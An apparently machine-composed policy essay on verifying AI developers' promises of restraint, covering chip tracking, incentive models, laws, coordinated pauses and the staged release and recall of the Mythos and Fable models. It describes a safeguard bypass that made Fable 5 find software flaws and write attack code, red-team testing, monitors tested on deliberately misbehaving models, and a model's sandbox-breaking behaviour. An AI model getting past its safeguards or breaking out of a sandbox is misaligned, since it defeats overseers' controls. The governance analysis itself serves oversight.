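Amodo's review of the field, which Lucid summarises, is mostly discouraging. The basic algorithms have advanced a lot, but Amodo rated four practical tasks as not on track: securing the auditing computers, reporting results, making sure that taps are correctly installed, and physical security. Nobody had started attacking recomputation systems to find their weaknesses. Lucid hopes some of these parts will withstand an independent attack within 18 months. Until then, a government that wanted to verify a pause would have to rely on counts, cable limits and people.

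### Undeclared sites

None of the equipment helps at a site inspectors don't know about. A reader of Cankaya's draft pointed out that the scheme would need reliable chip tracking before it could restrain a government working with its own companies. Cankaya agreed and considered the problem more political than technical. Another reader argued that monitoring could even make hidden sites more attractive, because engineers would want to avoid its costs and restrictions.

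Sales records are the best place to start. A handful of factories make nearly all advanced AI chips, and they depend on a few suppliers for memory and for the machines that print the circuits. Inspectors could follow each new chip from the factory to a registered data centre. Barnett expects this to be considerably easier than finding chips that companies have already sold. Smuggled chips may leave no formal records, and a government that expects an agreement could stockpile chips before the agreement takes effect.

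These records are more useful for checking a company than a state. A company has to buy or rent its chips, so the seller or cloud provider has its own invoices, which a court can demand. A state can order everyone involved to keep quiet, and it may refuse to let inspectors into military data centres even if it has nothing to hide there.

Large sites are also hard to conceal because they need so much electricity. If an H100 with its share of the server and cooling draws about 1.4 kilowatts, a site with 100,000 H100s needs 140 megawatts, about as much as a small city. Satellites can photograph the construction and the cooling equipment, and the power company has to connect the site. But 1,000 chips draw only 1.4 megawatts, as much as many ordinary factories, and could reach the draft treaty's ceiling of 10^24 FLOP in about a month.

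Intelligence agencies have to cover what other methods miss. Harack and colleagues consider the agencies' methods useful for learning the broad shape of another state's activities, such as its investments in chips and power, but not for learning what the chips compute. According to the essay on slowing training, agencies have historically estimated hidden stocks of things like tanks and warheads with a median error of about 15%. Chips may be easier to count, but the author doubts that anyone could rule out a state hiding 5% of them.

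If a country had 3 million H100s and hid 5% of them, it would have 150,000 chips outside the agreement. At the speed assumed for the ceiling, those chips could perform 10^24 operations in less than five hours. An agreement with a ceiling that low would therefore need far better intelligence than one meant only to prevent the largest training runs.

Secretly running a finished model takes even fewer chips. Barnett notes that a model trained on 10,000 or 100,000 chips can run on only a few. Satellites and power records would not reveal a cluster that small, and a few missing chips could easily go unnoticed among the errors in a national count. If someone copied a withheld model to such a site, inspectors would probably learn about it only from a person who knew, or from what the model was used to do.

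## What makes a promise of restraint credible

The credibility of a promise of restraint depends largely on what the company would gain and lose by breaking it. An inspector who could see every AI chip in the world would know only what developers were doing that day, but the promise concerns next month or next year, when the company may have a better model, a new chief executive or a rival just ahead of it.

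### When keeping a promise pays

A simple model treats the developer as a business that compares two amounts. It keeps its promise when:

p × L > G

Here p is the chance that others detect a violation, L is what the company loses if they do, and G is what it gains by breaking the promise. The loss can include fines, lost customers, resignations and stricter rules.

In an example with invented figures, a company has promised not to use its new model in research for 75 days. Breaking the promise would be worth $400 million, because the company's next product would go on sale earlier. Outsiders have a 20% chance of finding out, and discovery would cost the company $1 billion. The expected loss is $200 million, so cheating pays. If an embedded evaluator raised the chance of detection to 60%, the expected loss would be $600 million and the company would do better to keep its word. Raising the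 cost of discovery to $3 billion would have the same effect, even if the chance of detection stayed at 20%.

Penalties can make up for weak detection only to a point. If outsiders had a 1% chance of finding out, the loss would have to exceed $40 billion, which few companies could pay. The company also acts on its own estimate of the chance of being caught, so managers who are sure that nobody will talk may cheat even when the real chance is high.

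A company can also drop a promise openly. Everyone then knows, so p is 1 and the promise holds only if the loss exceeds the gain. Announcing a new policy usually hurts a company much less than getting caught in a lie, so promises are more likely to end with a public policy change than with a secret training run.

### When the gain comes first

The example assumes that the company loses the same amount whenever the violation is discovered. Suppose inspectors take a year to discover it. By then the company has used its head start to build models so far ahead that customers have no comparable alternative, so discovery costs it only $500 million. Even with a 60% chance of detection, the expected loss is $300 million, less than the $400 million gain.

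The delay alone would not have made cheating worthwhile. At an interest rate of 10%, a $1 billion fine that arrives a year late still costs about $909 million in today's money. Cheating is worthwhile because the violation has weakened the people who could punish it. A later fine also can't undo the result, since the company keeps what it learned from building the successor even if a court takes the profits.

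Late detection is an especially serious problem for a promise about recursive self-improvement. An annual audit might be enough for a promise to reserve some chips for safety research, because the company could make up a shortfall later. A promise not to use a model to build its successor requires either a check that detects violations within days or someone who can block the work before it starts.

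### Ways to raise the cost of breaking a promise

Patell and Guest (2026) examine an extreme version of this problem in *Demonstrating Restraint*. Patell works at GovAI, a research centre on AI governance, and Guest at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy. They ask how the United States could convince its adversaries that it would not use very powerful AI to threaten their survival. If it can't, an adversary might start a war to stop the United States from getting such AI.

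Two problems can make a promise of restraint hard to believe. One is the power shift, in which a country gains an overwhelming advantage and no longer fears the penalties that used to restrain it. The other is the type shift, in which the people in charge are replaced or change their minds. Companies have both problems, and their priorities can change faster than a country's. OpenAI, for example, promised one team 20% of its compute and dissolved that team within a year.

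Patell and Guest sort the possible remedies by when the promiser bears the cost and whether that cost depends on keeping the promise. The versions below apply their scheme to AI developers.

| Method | When the cost falls | A state's version | A company's version |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Tying hands** | Later, only if it breaks the promise | A public pledge that voters and other countries would hold it to | A contract or law with a penalty |
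| **Sunk cost** | Now, whatever it does later | Money spent on making its AI respect other countries' sovereignty | Sales lost during a delay |
| **Instalment cost** | Later, whatever it does | Continued funding for that research | Yearly spending on access for evaluators |
| **Reducible cost** | Now, with a refund for keeping the promise | Assets or chips that a third party holds | A cash deposit |
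| **Foreclosure** | None, because breaking the promise becomes impossible | Weapons that can fire only in defence | Weights locked with a key that the company does not hold alone |

Sunk and instalment costs are poor evidence of restraint. A peaceful state would incur them to avoid a war, but so would an aggressive one, which has even more to gain by keeping everyone calm until it is strong enough to attack. The same reasoning applies to a company that wants to ward off regulation until it is far ahead. Amodei's claim that Anthropic gave up much of its lead by holding back Mythos, if true, is decent evidence of what the company valued in the spring of 2026, but weaker evidence of what it will value in 2027. thezvi's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* concludes that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing to its own disadvantage and sometimes doesn't.

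Tying hands, which means making a promise one would be punished for breaking, works better for companies than for states. Patell and Guest doubt that American voters would punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary if the country gained from it, and a dominant country could ignore foreign disapproval. A company still has to obey courts, and its staff can leave. Amodei writes that he uses pressure from staff to influence rivals by asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices persuaded them. Once a few have done so, he writes, the other companies almost always take more interest in the practice. But thezvi points out that a candidate may praise such a practice to seem a good fit for Anthropic, so rivals could overestimate how much recruits care.

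A deposit also suits a company better than a state. Patell and Guest describe difficulties with asking the United States to put assets in escrow, where a third party holds them until the country has met the conditions. The United States could wait until it got the assets back and then attack, or it might take them back by force. Any amount it could afford to deposit might also be too small to matter if AI had made the country enormously rich. They suggest placing American AI chips in another country, where Americans could use them remotely but the host could seize or destroy them after a violation.

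A company could deposit money that it can't recover by force before a waiting period, and get it back a year later unless an evaluator found a violation. In the invented example, with a 60% chance of detection and no other penalty, a deposit of more than $667 million would make cheating unprofitable. The year's delay leaves time for evidence from whistleblowers and slow audits. Patell and Guest note that such arrangements have little precedent, and a company would want an appeal procedure before risking that much money on an evaluator's judgement.

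Foreclosure would be the most convincing method, but it needs the most verification. A developer could encrypt a withheld model's weights and give part of the key to a trustee, so that nobody could run the model without the trustee's agreement. This works only if no other copy exists, and it would also stop safety research on the model. A developer could instead train the model to refuse to help with AI research. But Patell and Guest note that anyone with the weights can undo this kind of training with few resources, and the developer has them. The guarantee would also have to extend to every successor the model helped build.

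Patell and Guest suggest dealing with changes of mind by giving Congress more say before the United States uses force and by appointing officials with a record of restraint. A company could similarly require an independent body's consent before lifting a restraint, so that a new chief executive would have to persuade people he did not appoint. None of these measures is enough alone, but Patell and Guest think that several together might be, particularly when the other side is uncertain about American intentions rather than convinced that they are hostile.

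### Anthropic's broken link between safeguards and pausing

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, committed the company not to train or release models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. Version 3, which took effect on 24 February 2026, replaced this promise to pause unilaterally with published safety goals and regular risk reports. It also separates what Anthropic will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

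Anthropic argued that if careful developers paused alone, the least careful ones would set the pace, and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research at the frontier. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told Time that unilateral commitments no longer made sense while competitors were racing ahead.

Critics reply that competition was foreseeable in 2023, and that a promise to pause matters only when pausing hurts. Making restraint depend on rivals doesn't solve this. Anthropic later offered to slow down if every rival did the same, but Tech Trenches objected that Anthropic would never have to, because at least one rival would always refuse.

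The old pledge was also weaker than it sounded. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) quotes a clause under which Anthropic might lower its required safeguards if another developer reached the same dangerous capabilities without equivalent protection. The February revision broadened this existing exception. But Stelling and colleagues credit Anthropic for publishing its reasons at length, which other developers had not done when they weakened their policies.

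Anthropic's argument may be right about what is best for the world, but it implies that the original promise was not credible. The change was public, the gain from staying in the race was very large, and the loss was small enough that Anthropic could list its shares nine months later. The company then delayed a training run in November without having promised to. So a company can hold back without a pledge, but outsiders have little basis for predicting when it will do so again. Amodei writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that it could not build AI safely, a condition only Anthropic can observe.

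### What developers have put in writing

Stelling and colleagues scored the safety frameworks of 12 companies against 65 criteria, most of them adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%, with a median of 18%. The scores measure what companies commit to in writing, and companies may do more or less in practice. The wording still matters a great deal when judging a promise, because nobody can hold a company to a commitment it never wrote down.

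Outside checks were among the weakest parts:

- **Reports:** none of the 12 companies promised to let outside evaluators write their findings independently and without suppression.
- **Safeguards against misuse:** only OpenAI and G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates, described any outside verification that these worked, and both left it to their own discretion.
- **Audits:** G42 promised a yearly external audit of whether it followed its framework. Anthropic promised a review about once a year, but only of whether it had followed its procedures, not of whether the results were safe.

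Promises to pause were vague too. OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and xAI scored highest on this criterion, with 50% each. Yet xAI wrote only that it "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system" if the risks were unjustifiable, so an auditor couldn't find it in breach for leaving the system running. Between February and August 2025, xAI replaced "would" with "may" throughout its framework and dropped a commitment to let outsiders test its safeguards.

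A company that adopted its peers' best provision on each point would score 54%, three times the median, so the newness of the field doesn't fully explain the low scores. The gap was widest in governance, where developers could copy risk committees and internal audits from banks.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The one-page document sets out four layers of oversight. A company monitors its models during training and use, an internal team checks that the monitoring works, an independent outsider checks the monitoring again, and a board committee separate from management receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

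The third layer goes further than most of the frameworks Stelling and colleagues reviewed. But Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the document doesn't name a common auditor or specify a testing method. Each company can therefore choose an auditor and a test that suit it, though the signatories agreed to meet regularly to develop standards. The four layers also concern safety controls, so a company could satisfy all of them without withholding or delaying anything.

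*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as voluntary, and the accord creates no new regulatory requirements. ABP Live's *Trump's 'Super Intelligence' AI Accord* quotes Trump praising the companies for "tremendous self-policing". In the model's terms, the outside auditors might raise the chance of detection, but the accord adds no fine or other formal loss. A company that ignored it would mainly risk embarrassment and the president's displeasure. The text leaves open the possibility that some of its provisions will become law.

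### What the law adds

By December 2026, laws in some places required developers to describe and report their risks, but very few required an outside audit.

| Law | Status in December 2026 | Main duties | Outside checks | Highest penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **California:** Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act | In force since January 2026 | Publish and follow a safety framework; report critical incidents, usually within 15 days | Must describe any it uses | $1 million per violation |
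| **New York:** RAISE Act | Signed; main duties begin on 1 January 2027 | Similar framework; report incidents within 72 hours | No mandatory audit | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |
| **European Union:** AI Act | Duties since August 2025; fines possible since August 2026 | Assess and reduce severe risks; report serious incidents | Independent evaluation, with exceptions, for companies that follow the EU's code of practice | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

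In 2025, Illinois legislators considered requiring yearly outside audits, but no such audit appears to have been due there by December 2026.

California's law matters most for a withheld model because it covers internal use. Large developers must regularly send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models that only their own staff use. They must also follow the framework they publish. If Anthropic wrote its 14-day wait into that document, California could fine it for ignoring the wait. But a company can openly withdraw such a commitment without penalty if it publishes the new framework and its reasons within 30 days. Stelling and colleagues add that it is unclear what counts as violating a framework, which is a difficulty where the framework uses the word "may".

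The fine is also small compared with the potential gain. If a company expected to gain $400 million, fines of at most $1 million per violation would outweigh the gain only if it committed more than 400 violations and was certain to be caught. The European penalty could reach $1.5 billion for a company with a turnover of $50 billion, enough to outweigh the same gain if the chance of detection exceeded 27%. However, the European duties apply mainly to models offered on the EU market, so a model that never leaves the laboratory may be largely exempt.

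Amodei's proposals would close part of this gap. According to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), he wants mandatory risk assessments when a company starts training a new frontier model, when it starts using one internally, and before release. Government agencies or auditors they approve would test the models, and the authorities could block training or internal use that posed an unacceptable risk. Blocking work in advance is the best remedy when a developer could benefit from a violation before anyone can punish it.

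Amodei also wants federal law to set a minimum and let states go further in many areas. The White House (2026), by contrast, has asked Congress to override state AI laws that the administration considers too burdensome. Its legislative framework was still a proposal in July.

### Misleading investors and customers

A developer that lies about its restraint may break laws that have nothing to do with AI. Under the US Securities Act, people who buy shares in a public offering can sue the company over a false statement of an important fact in its registration document, without proving that it meant to deceive them. Anthropic described its training delay in such a document, so if it invented the delay, it took a considerable risk for a small benefit.

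This protection is limited. It works better for claims about past decisions, such as Anthropic's statement to investors that it had chosen to delay a run, than for claims about future plans. A statement that a company intends to be cautious next year is true if its managers sincerely intend it when they sign, even if they change their minds a month later. Investors can also recover only what they lost, so if a company secretly trained a better model and its share price rose, shareholders would have little to sue for, even though the public might be in more danger.

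The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, can act against companies that deceive customers about something that affects their choices. This clearly covers a false claim that a company doesn't train on customers' data, but it may not cover a false claim about a training run's start date, because few people choose a chatbot on that basis. For a first deception, the agency usually gets an order to stop rather than a fine, and large penalties come when a company breaks the order. Facebook paid $5 billion in 2019 for violating a 2012 order about its privacy promises.

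Under Amodei's plan, a company that followed every AI rule would still be liable for harm it caused through carelessness. Compliance would therefore be a weaker legal defense, but this liability would not address a broken promise that had not yet harmed anyone.

### Pausing together

Anthropic dropped its pledge because a developer that pauses alone lets others take the lead. If all the leading developers pause together, none of them falls behind, so each has a better reason to promise. But a joint pause also increases the reward for cheating, because a company that secretly keeps training while its rivals pause pulls ahead of all of them.

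In the scheme that *Coordinated Pausing* proposes, one developer's failed test leads the others to pause too. Besides stopping training and releases, all of them would restrict access to similar models already on sale and hold back related research papers. The proposal comes in four versions:

1. Each developer decides for itself whether to pause, under public pressure.
2. The developers agree in advance on when they will all pause.
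3. They hire the same auditor, who tests all their models and tells everyone when one fails.
4. The law requires them to run the tests and pause.

The later versions generally carry heavier penalties for cheating. A company that breaks the first risks only its reputation, while the second and third could use contracts that let the other companies sue. The third also speeds up detection, because one auditor sees every company's results. The paper leaves two central questions open: how dangerous a capability has to be to trigger a pause, and how similar another company's model must be before that company has to stop too. Companies would have a strong reason to dispute both once a pause began to cost them money.

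Competition law is a further obstacle. The US Sherman Act forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrict trade, and an agreement not to release products looks a lot like one. A safety motive may not make it legal. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down an engineers' association's ban on competitive bidding, rejecting the argument that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for an agreement with Daimler to limit competition on technology for cleaning diesel exhaust. So an agreement can be illegal even if it only limits how quickly or how far companies develop a technology. A court might be more lenient towards a narrow safety standard, but a company's lawyers would be reluctant to take that risk.

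*Coordinated Pausing* suggests that using an auditor as a go-between could avoid some of these problems, because the developers would not have to exchange information directly. This helps less if the developers reach an agreement through the auditor. US courts found that Apple had organised an illegal price agreement between five book publishers, though it was not a publisher itself.

Companies could instead ask the Justice Department to review a plan in advance and say whether it would sue, but a favourable letter would not stop private parties from suing. The Defense Production Act offers stronger protection. It lets the government sponsor voluntary agreements between competitors for national defence, and it gives participants a defence against antitrust claims. The government used it in 2020 to coordinate medical supplies during the pandemic. The president's signature on the White House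 Accord does not provide this protection by itself.

The fourth version of the proposal largely avoids the problem, because companies that obey a law have not made an agreement with one another. It also binds developers that would never have volunteered. But it would take time, because Congress would have to pass the law first.

### Who writes the rules

If rivals may coordinate only with the government's help, the companies already in the lead will try to shape that help. Karpf (2026) argues in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Amodei is doing this. He accepts that Amodei is sincere but points out that the September proposals all benefit Anthropic and would have the government require practices the company has already adopted.

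Karpf is especially doubtful about embedded evaluators. He argues that bank supervisors are effective because the government requires them and can impose heavy fines. Evaluators who sit beside Anthropic's engineers and do similar work for a fifth of the pay will, he says, eventually apply for jobs there. If Anthropic's backers pay the evaluators as much as its engineers, the evaluators are no longer independent. He compares the arrangement to Arthur Andersen's relationship with Enron, whose accounts it approved before the energy company collapsed in 2001. Karpf would rather the Federal Trade Commission enforce existing law aggressively and hold companies liable for harm.

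Amodei acknowledged in September that calls for regulation had led people to accuse him of regulatory capture, in which an industry gets its regulator to serve the industry's interests. His November proposals address part of this accusation. They would give public authorities the power to test models and block them, which is much closer to bank supervision than the voluntary scheme Karpf criticised. They would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, so a small newcomer would not have to pay for audits. The proposed wait of 60 to 90 days might even help challengers, because the company with the most capable model would usually have to wait first.

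None of this settles who would choose the thresholds. A capability test that Anthropic's models happen to pass, or an approved auditor that already knows Anthropic's systems, would give the company an advantage that outsiders might not notice. Karpf's point about pay also remains unanswered, and it applies to METR's staff even though METR takes no money from the companies it evaluates. thezvi worries instead that the safety standard Anthropic wants others to copy is far too low.

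The think tank IFP proposes that policymakers judge any measure partly by whether it disadvantages cautious companies and whether it creates a regulator that someone is likely to misuse. It also recommends setting in advance the level of risk at which AI research would have to slow down. This could make agreement easier, because people who doubt that AI will ever automate its own development can accept a limit they never expect to reach. It would also make special treatment harder to hide, because a company that wanted a higher limit after reaching the old one would have to ask for it in public.

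## Releasing or reallocating what was held back

Any agreement to hold something back needs terms for ending the restraint. If the developer alone decides when to end it, outsiders may be able to verify the restraint every week and still not know how long it will last. A complete release rule specifies the condition the developer has to meet, the evidence that it has done so, who judges that evidence, how much the developer may release at once, and how to reverse the release if it goes wrong.

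Suppose a company withholds a model because it is good at hacking. The rule for releasing it might let the company offer the model to 200 vetted security teams once an outside laboratory has attacked its safeguards for 20 business days without finding a general way past them. The laboratory would publish its verdict, and the company would have to cut off access within an hour if someone later found such a method. People could still argue about what counts as a general method, but outsiders would have specific conditions to check, which they would not have if the company promised only to release the model "when it is safe."

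### If-then commitments

A 2024 primer from the Carnegie Endowment, a US think tank, gives an early and clear statement of such a rule, which it calls an if-then commitment. If a model has a certain dangerous capability, the developer must have certain safeguards in place, and must delay release or further development until they are. The primer's author had helped develop the idea the year before.

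The main example is a model's ability to advise someone so well that they have a substantial chance of making and releasing a catastrophic chemical or biological weapon. The developer of such a model would have to ensure that even determined users reliably failed to get this advice, and store the weights so securely that terrorists were highly unlikely to obtain them. A developer that couldn't do both should not release the model or even keep it.

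The "if" is hard to test directly. The ideal experiment would give novices a laboratory and the model, ask them to make a weapon, and compare them with a group without the model. Nobody can run that, so researchers sometimes use a harmless organism that poses similar difficulties. More often they ask the model questions that are easier than the real task. A model that fails the easy questions is probably far from the dangerous capability, but one that passes may or may not have it. The primer therefore recommends leaving a buffer by requiring safeguards as soon as tests suggest the capability is near.

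To test a model's safeguards, a team of attackers tries to get dangerous behaviour out of the protected model and certifies the safeguards only if it fails. A developer with a very capable model will usually have to rely on this test, because it can no longer show that the model is too weak to be dangerous.

A developer that commits to release terms can still rewrite them before they apply. In September 2023 Anthropic promised to define its fourth safety level, including the tests that would give early warning of it, by the time it reached the third. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 with third-level protections because the model might help novices make biological weapons. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported that the policy then in force still lacked those warning tests. Anthropic replied that the 2023 policy was outdated and that a revision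 in October 2024 had changed how the levels worked. It had published the change in a marked-up document that few readers would have opened. A release rule should therefore include conditions for changing it, such as keeping the old terms for any model whose training has already begun.

### Which conditions outsiders can check

Developers have tied releases to several kinds of condition, and some are much easier to check than others.

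| Condition | Example | What an outsider needs | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A date** | Anthropic's 14-day wait | Records of when training ended | The date may come before anyone has reduced the danger |
| **A test result** | A model scores below an agreed limit | Access to the model and a secret test | The developer may want a low score |
| **A safeguard in place** | Filters that block requests for attack code | Permission to attack the version on sale | A run of failed attacks doesn't rule out a successful one |
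| **A monitoring milestone** | A successor to monitoring a model's written reasoning | A trial on planted misbehaviour | Nobody has set the pass mark |
| **A rival's conduct** | Every leading developer adopts the same limit | Evidence from all of them | One refusal can decide the matter for everyone |

Setting a release date requires the least judgement, but the date need not have any connection to safety. Test results and safeguards relate more directly to what people worry about, and outsiders can check both if the developer cooperates.

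OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wants developers to reach a monitoring milestone before they pass his proposed ceiling on log-perplexity. He hasn't specified the milestone, but testers could define one by secretly training a model to misbehave in 300 known cases and checking whether the developer's monitoring system finds them. If it found all 300, they could be 95% confident that it misses at most about 1% of cases of that kind. It would also have to raise few false alarms, because otherwise a system that flagged everything would pass. The model might still misbehave in ways the testers hadn't thought to plant.

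A developer can make holding back conditional on what its rivals do. It might promise to hold back for as long as they do, which gives each of them some reason to continue. Or it might release its model as soon as a rival releases a similar one, in which case the least careful company decides when they all release. The second condition is easier to check, since anyone can see which models are on sale.

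### How access to Mythos widened

Anthropic's Mythos models went through most of these conditions within eight months. The company widened access several times, and the US government cut off access once.

| Date in 2026 | Who had access | What someone had shown, and to whom | Who decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| **7 April** | About 50 partners (Mythos Preview) | Anthropic's test results, to the public | Anthropic |
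| **2 June** | About 150 more organisations | Each newcomer's security, to Anthropic | Anthropic, after working with the US government and others |
| **9 June** | Everyone (Fable 5); existing partners (Mythos 5) | The safeguards, to government and private testers | Anthropic |
| **12 June** | Nobody | A way past the safeguards, to the US government | US government |
| **26 June** | Over 100 US organisations (Mythos 5) | Progress on the government's concerns; details not public | US Commerce Department |
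| **1 July** | Everyone again (Fable 5) | An improved filter, to government testers | US government, which lifted its controls on 30 June |
| **6 October** | Security teams that apply, in three tiers | The applicants' credentials, to Anthropic | Anthropic |
| **9 November** | Everyone (Fable 5.2); approved applicants (Mythos 5.2) | The model, to three outside testers | Anthropic |

In the technical document for Mythos Preview, Anthropic said it had decided against general release because of the model's large increase in capabilities. The first users were members of Project Glasswing, a programme for finding and fixing flaws in important software. The programmer Simon Willison quotes Anthropic as saying in April that it would widen access only after making progress on safeguards that detect and block the most dangerous outputs. It planned to try these safeguards on a less risky Opus model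 first. Willison thought the delay was a reasonable trade-off.

Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), published on 2 June, repeated the condition in stronger words. General release would need "highly robust safeguards", which neither Anthropic nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet built. One week later, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) noted the short interval, given that Anthropic had considered no existing safeguards sufficient. Anthropic may have finished building the safeguards that week, or it may have decided that weaker ones were enough. Outsiders couldn't tell which, because it had never said how robust the safeguards had to be.

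Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share one underlying model. In Fable 5, classifiers detect requests about hacking and biology and send them to an older model, Opus 4.8. Jacobs reports in *Anthropic launches powerful Fable 5 model publicly* that Anthropic tuned these filters to block too much rather than too little. Diane Penn, the company's head of product management, called the split the most viable approach it had considered. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to trusted partners.

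Outside testing gave some support to the safeguards. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes how the US government, the AI Security Institute, private organisations and Anthropic's own staff spent thousands of hours attacking them before launch. None of these testers found a universal jailbreak of the kind that worked on GPT-5.5, though Anthropic had warned that someone would probably find one eventually.

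### The recall and the return of Fable 5

On 12 June, three days after the launch, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off every foreign national, including the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) attributes the order to a bypass that Amazon researchers had found. It made Fable 5 identify several software flaws and, in one case, write code that demonstrated an attack. Anthropic repeated the work with other models and reports that several weaker ones found the same flaws, and that every model it tried, including the small Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. If so, the bypass gave attackers very little that they couldn't get from other models. However, Anthropic ran these tests itself and had a commercial interest in putting Fable 5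 back on sale.

On 26 June the Commerce Department let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to what it called trusted partners. Fatimah (2026), in *US allows partial release of Anthropic's Mythos AI model*, reports that these were more than 100 companies and institutions. Wingrove and Metz (2026), in *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*, quote the letter in which the department credited Anthropic with "significant progress", but say it was unclear what the company had been required to do.

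Four days later the government lifted its controls on both models. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time but also flagged more harmless coding requests. Anthropic also says that researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and found both extraordinarily strong. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick described a broader aim, saying that the government had spent the two weeks making sure that Fable had "alignment" with US interests (Fortune, 2026). A tester can quickly check whether a safeguard blocks one technique, but alignment with US interests is too vague to check that way.

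The episode shows that a developer can reverse a release quickly when the weights stay on its own servers. If Anthropic had published the weights, the order would have achieved little. But the company still couldn't take back whatever users had learned in three days.

A rule for reversing releases would have helped both sides. Anthropic has begun drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, which would score each jailbreak on four questions:

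- How far does it take an attacker beyond tools that are already available?
- How many different kinds of attack does it work for?
- How much skill and effort does it take to use?
- How easily could someone else discover it?

Anthropic says the Amazon technique would score low on the first two. The company proposes to start countermeasures against the most severe jailbreaks as soon as it confirms their severity. The draft doesn't yet specify what score should lead to a recall, or who would do the scoring if the developer and the government disagreed.

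It is also unclear which part of the government would judge releases. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75* reports that an executive order signed the week before Fable's launch asked companies to hand over new models 30 days before general release. The order divided the testing among several security agencies, including the National Security Agency. That June, OpenAI also limited its GPT-5.6 model to partners the government had approved, according to Wingrove and Metz. In practice, the government was judging releases before anyone had published the standard it would apply.

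### From invitation to application

Over the summer and autumn, Anthropic replaced invitations with applications. Its *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* describes putting Mythos 5 inside existing security products, so that more organisations could benefit from the model without using it directly. In October, Anthropic opened an expanded Cyber Verification Program with three levels of access and moved the original partners into one of them, according to its *Project Glasswing* (2026). In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Anthropic also invites biomedical researchers to apply.

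An inspector who wanted to know who could use Mythos would need more than the list of approved applicants. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that business customers outside the programme can use the model through Claude Security, a product that scans code for flaws. These customers get some of the model's abilities, but perhaps not the ones an attacker would want most.

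Records of use are incomplete too. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* explains that the company normally keeps Mythos users' data for 30 days to look for misuse. But some vetted security customers who were already exempt from data storage can remain exempt until a new monitoring system is ready. These customers have some of the least restricted access, and an inspector would have none of their conversations to examine.

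Anthropic also released more of the capability by loosening the public version's filters. In early testing, Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests than its predecessor, including about 60% fewer for hacking and 40% fewer for biology. The company says the safeguards are as robust as before, which is possible if nearly all the newly permitted requests are harmless. The AI Security Institute, METR and a firm called Frontier Design tested the underlying model before release, but testing the model doesn't by itself show that the new filters are as good as the old ones. An embedded evaluator could check by reading a random sample of requests that the old filter would have blocked and the new one allows. A release rule should count a looser filter as a release, because it can give the public new abilities even if the list of users stays the same.

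### Taking the decision out of one party's hands

At each of these steps, either Anthropic or the US government could act alone. Three kinds of mechanism would prevent that.

The simplest mechanism is escrow. Businesses already use it for software, so that customers can get the source code if the supplier goes bankrupt. A developer could similarly deposit the weights of a withheld model with a trustee. For frontier models this is still only a proposal, and it requires a trustee who can protect the weights from theft by foreign intelligence services.

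Chips that need a renewed licence would control computing rather than a file. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "Compute Pause Button" that includes offline licensing. The licensing body sends each chip a signed message that permits a certain number of operations. The chip checks the signature, counts down as it works, and stops at zero unless its owner has obtained another licence. The chip needs no permanent connection to the licensing body.

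Suppose each licence covers 10^20 operations. A chip that does 4 × 10^14 operations a second would use up its licence in about 2.9 days, and 1,000 such chips would do 10^23 operations in that time, a tenth of the draft treaty's ceiling. A body that stopped issuing licences could therefore halt the cluster within three days of work, without finding it or sending anyone there. Short licences make a pause quicker to impose, but a fault at the licensing body could also shut down hospitals and banks that depend on the same chips.

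Some of the components exist. Intel has sold server processors with extra functions that customers could unlock later by buying a licence. But no AI chip on sale enforces a limit like this against a determined owner, and Al Ramiah and colleagues concede that the mechanisms requiring hardware changes are not ready. They also propose model locking, which would restrict the models a chip can run. Chips already in use would need replacing or modifying, and anyone who stole the licensing body's signing key could issue licences to themselves.

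### Splitting a key

Splitting a key among several holders protects it from theft and from misuse by any one of them. The most common method dates from 1979, when the cryptographer Adi Shamir showed how to divide a secret so that any group of a chosen size can recover it but no smaller group can.

Suppose the secret is 7 and any two of three people should be able to recover it. The person who sets up the scheme picks a random slope, here 3, and draws the line

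f(x) = 7 + 3x

The secret is f(0) = 7, the height at which the line crosses the vertical axis. The first holder gets f(1) = 10, the second f(2) = 13 and the third f(3) = 16. Two points determine a line, so any two holders can recover the secret. For example, the first and third can work out that the line rises by 6 over two steps, or 3 per step, and then calculate f(0) as 10 − 3 = 7.

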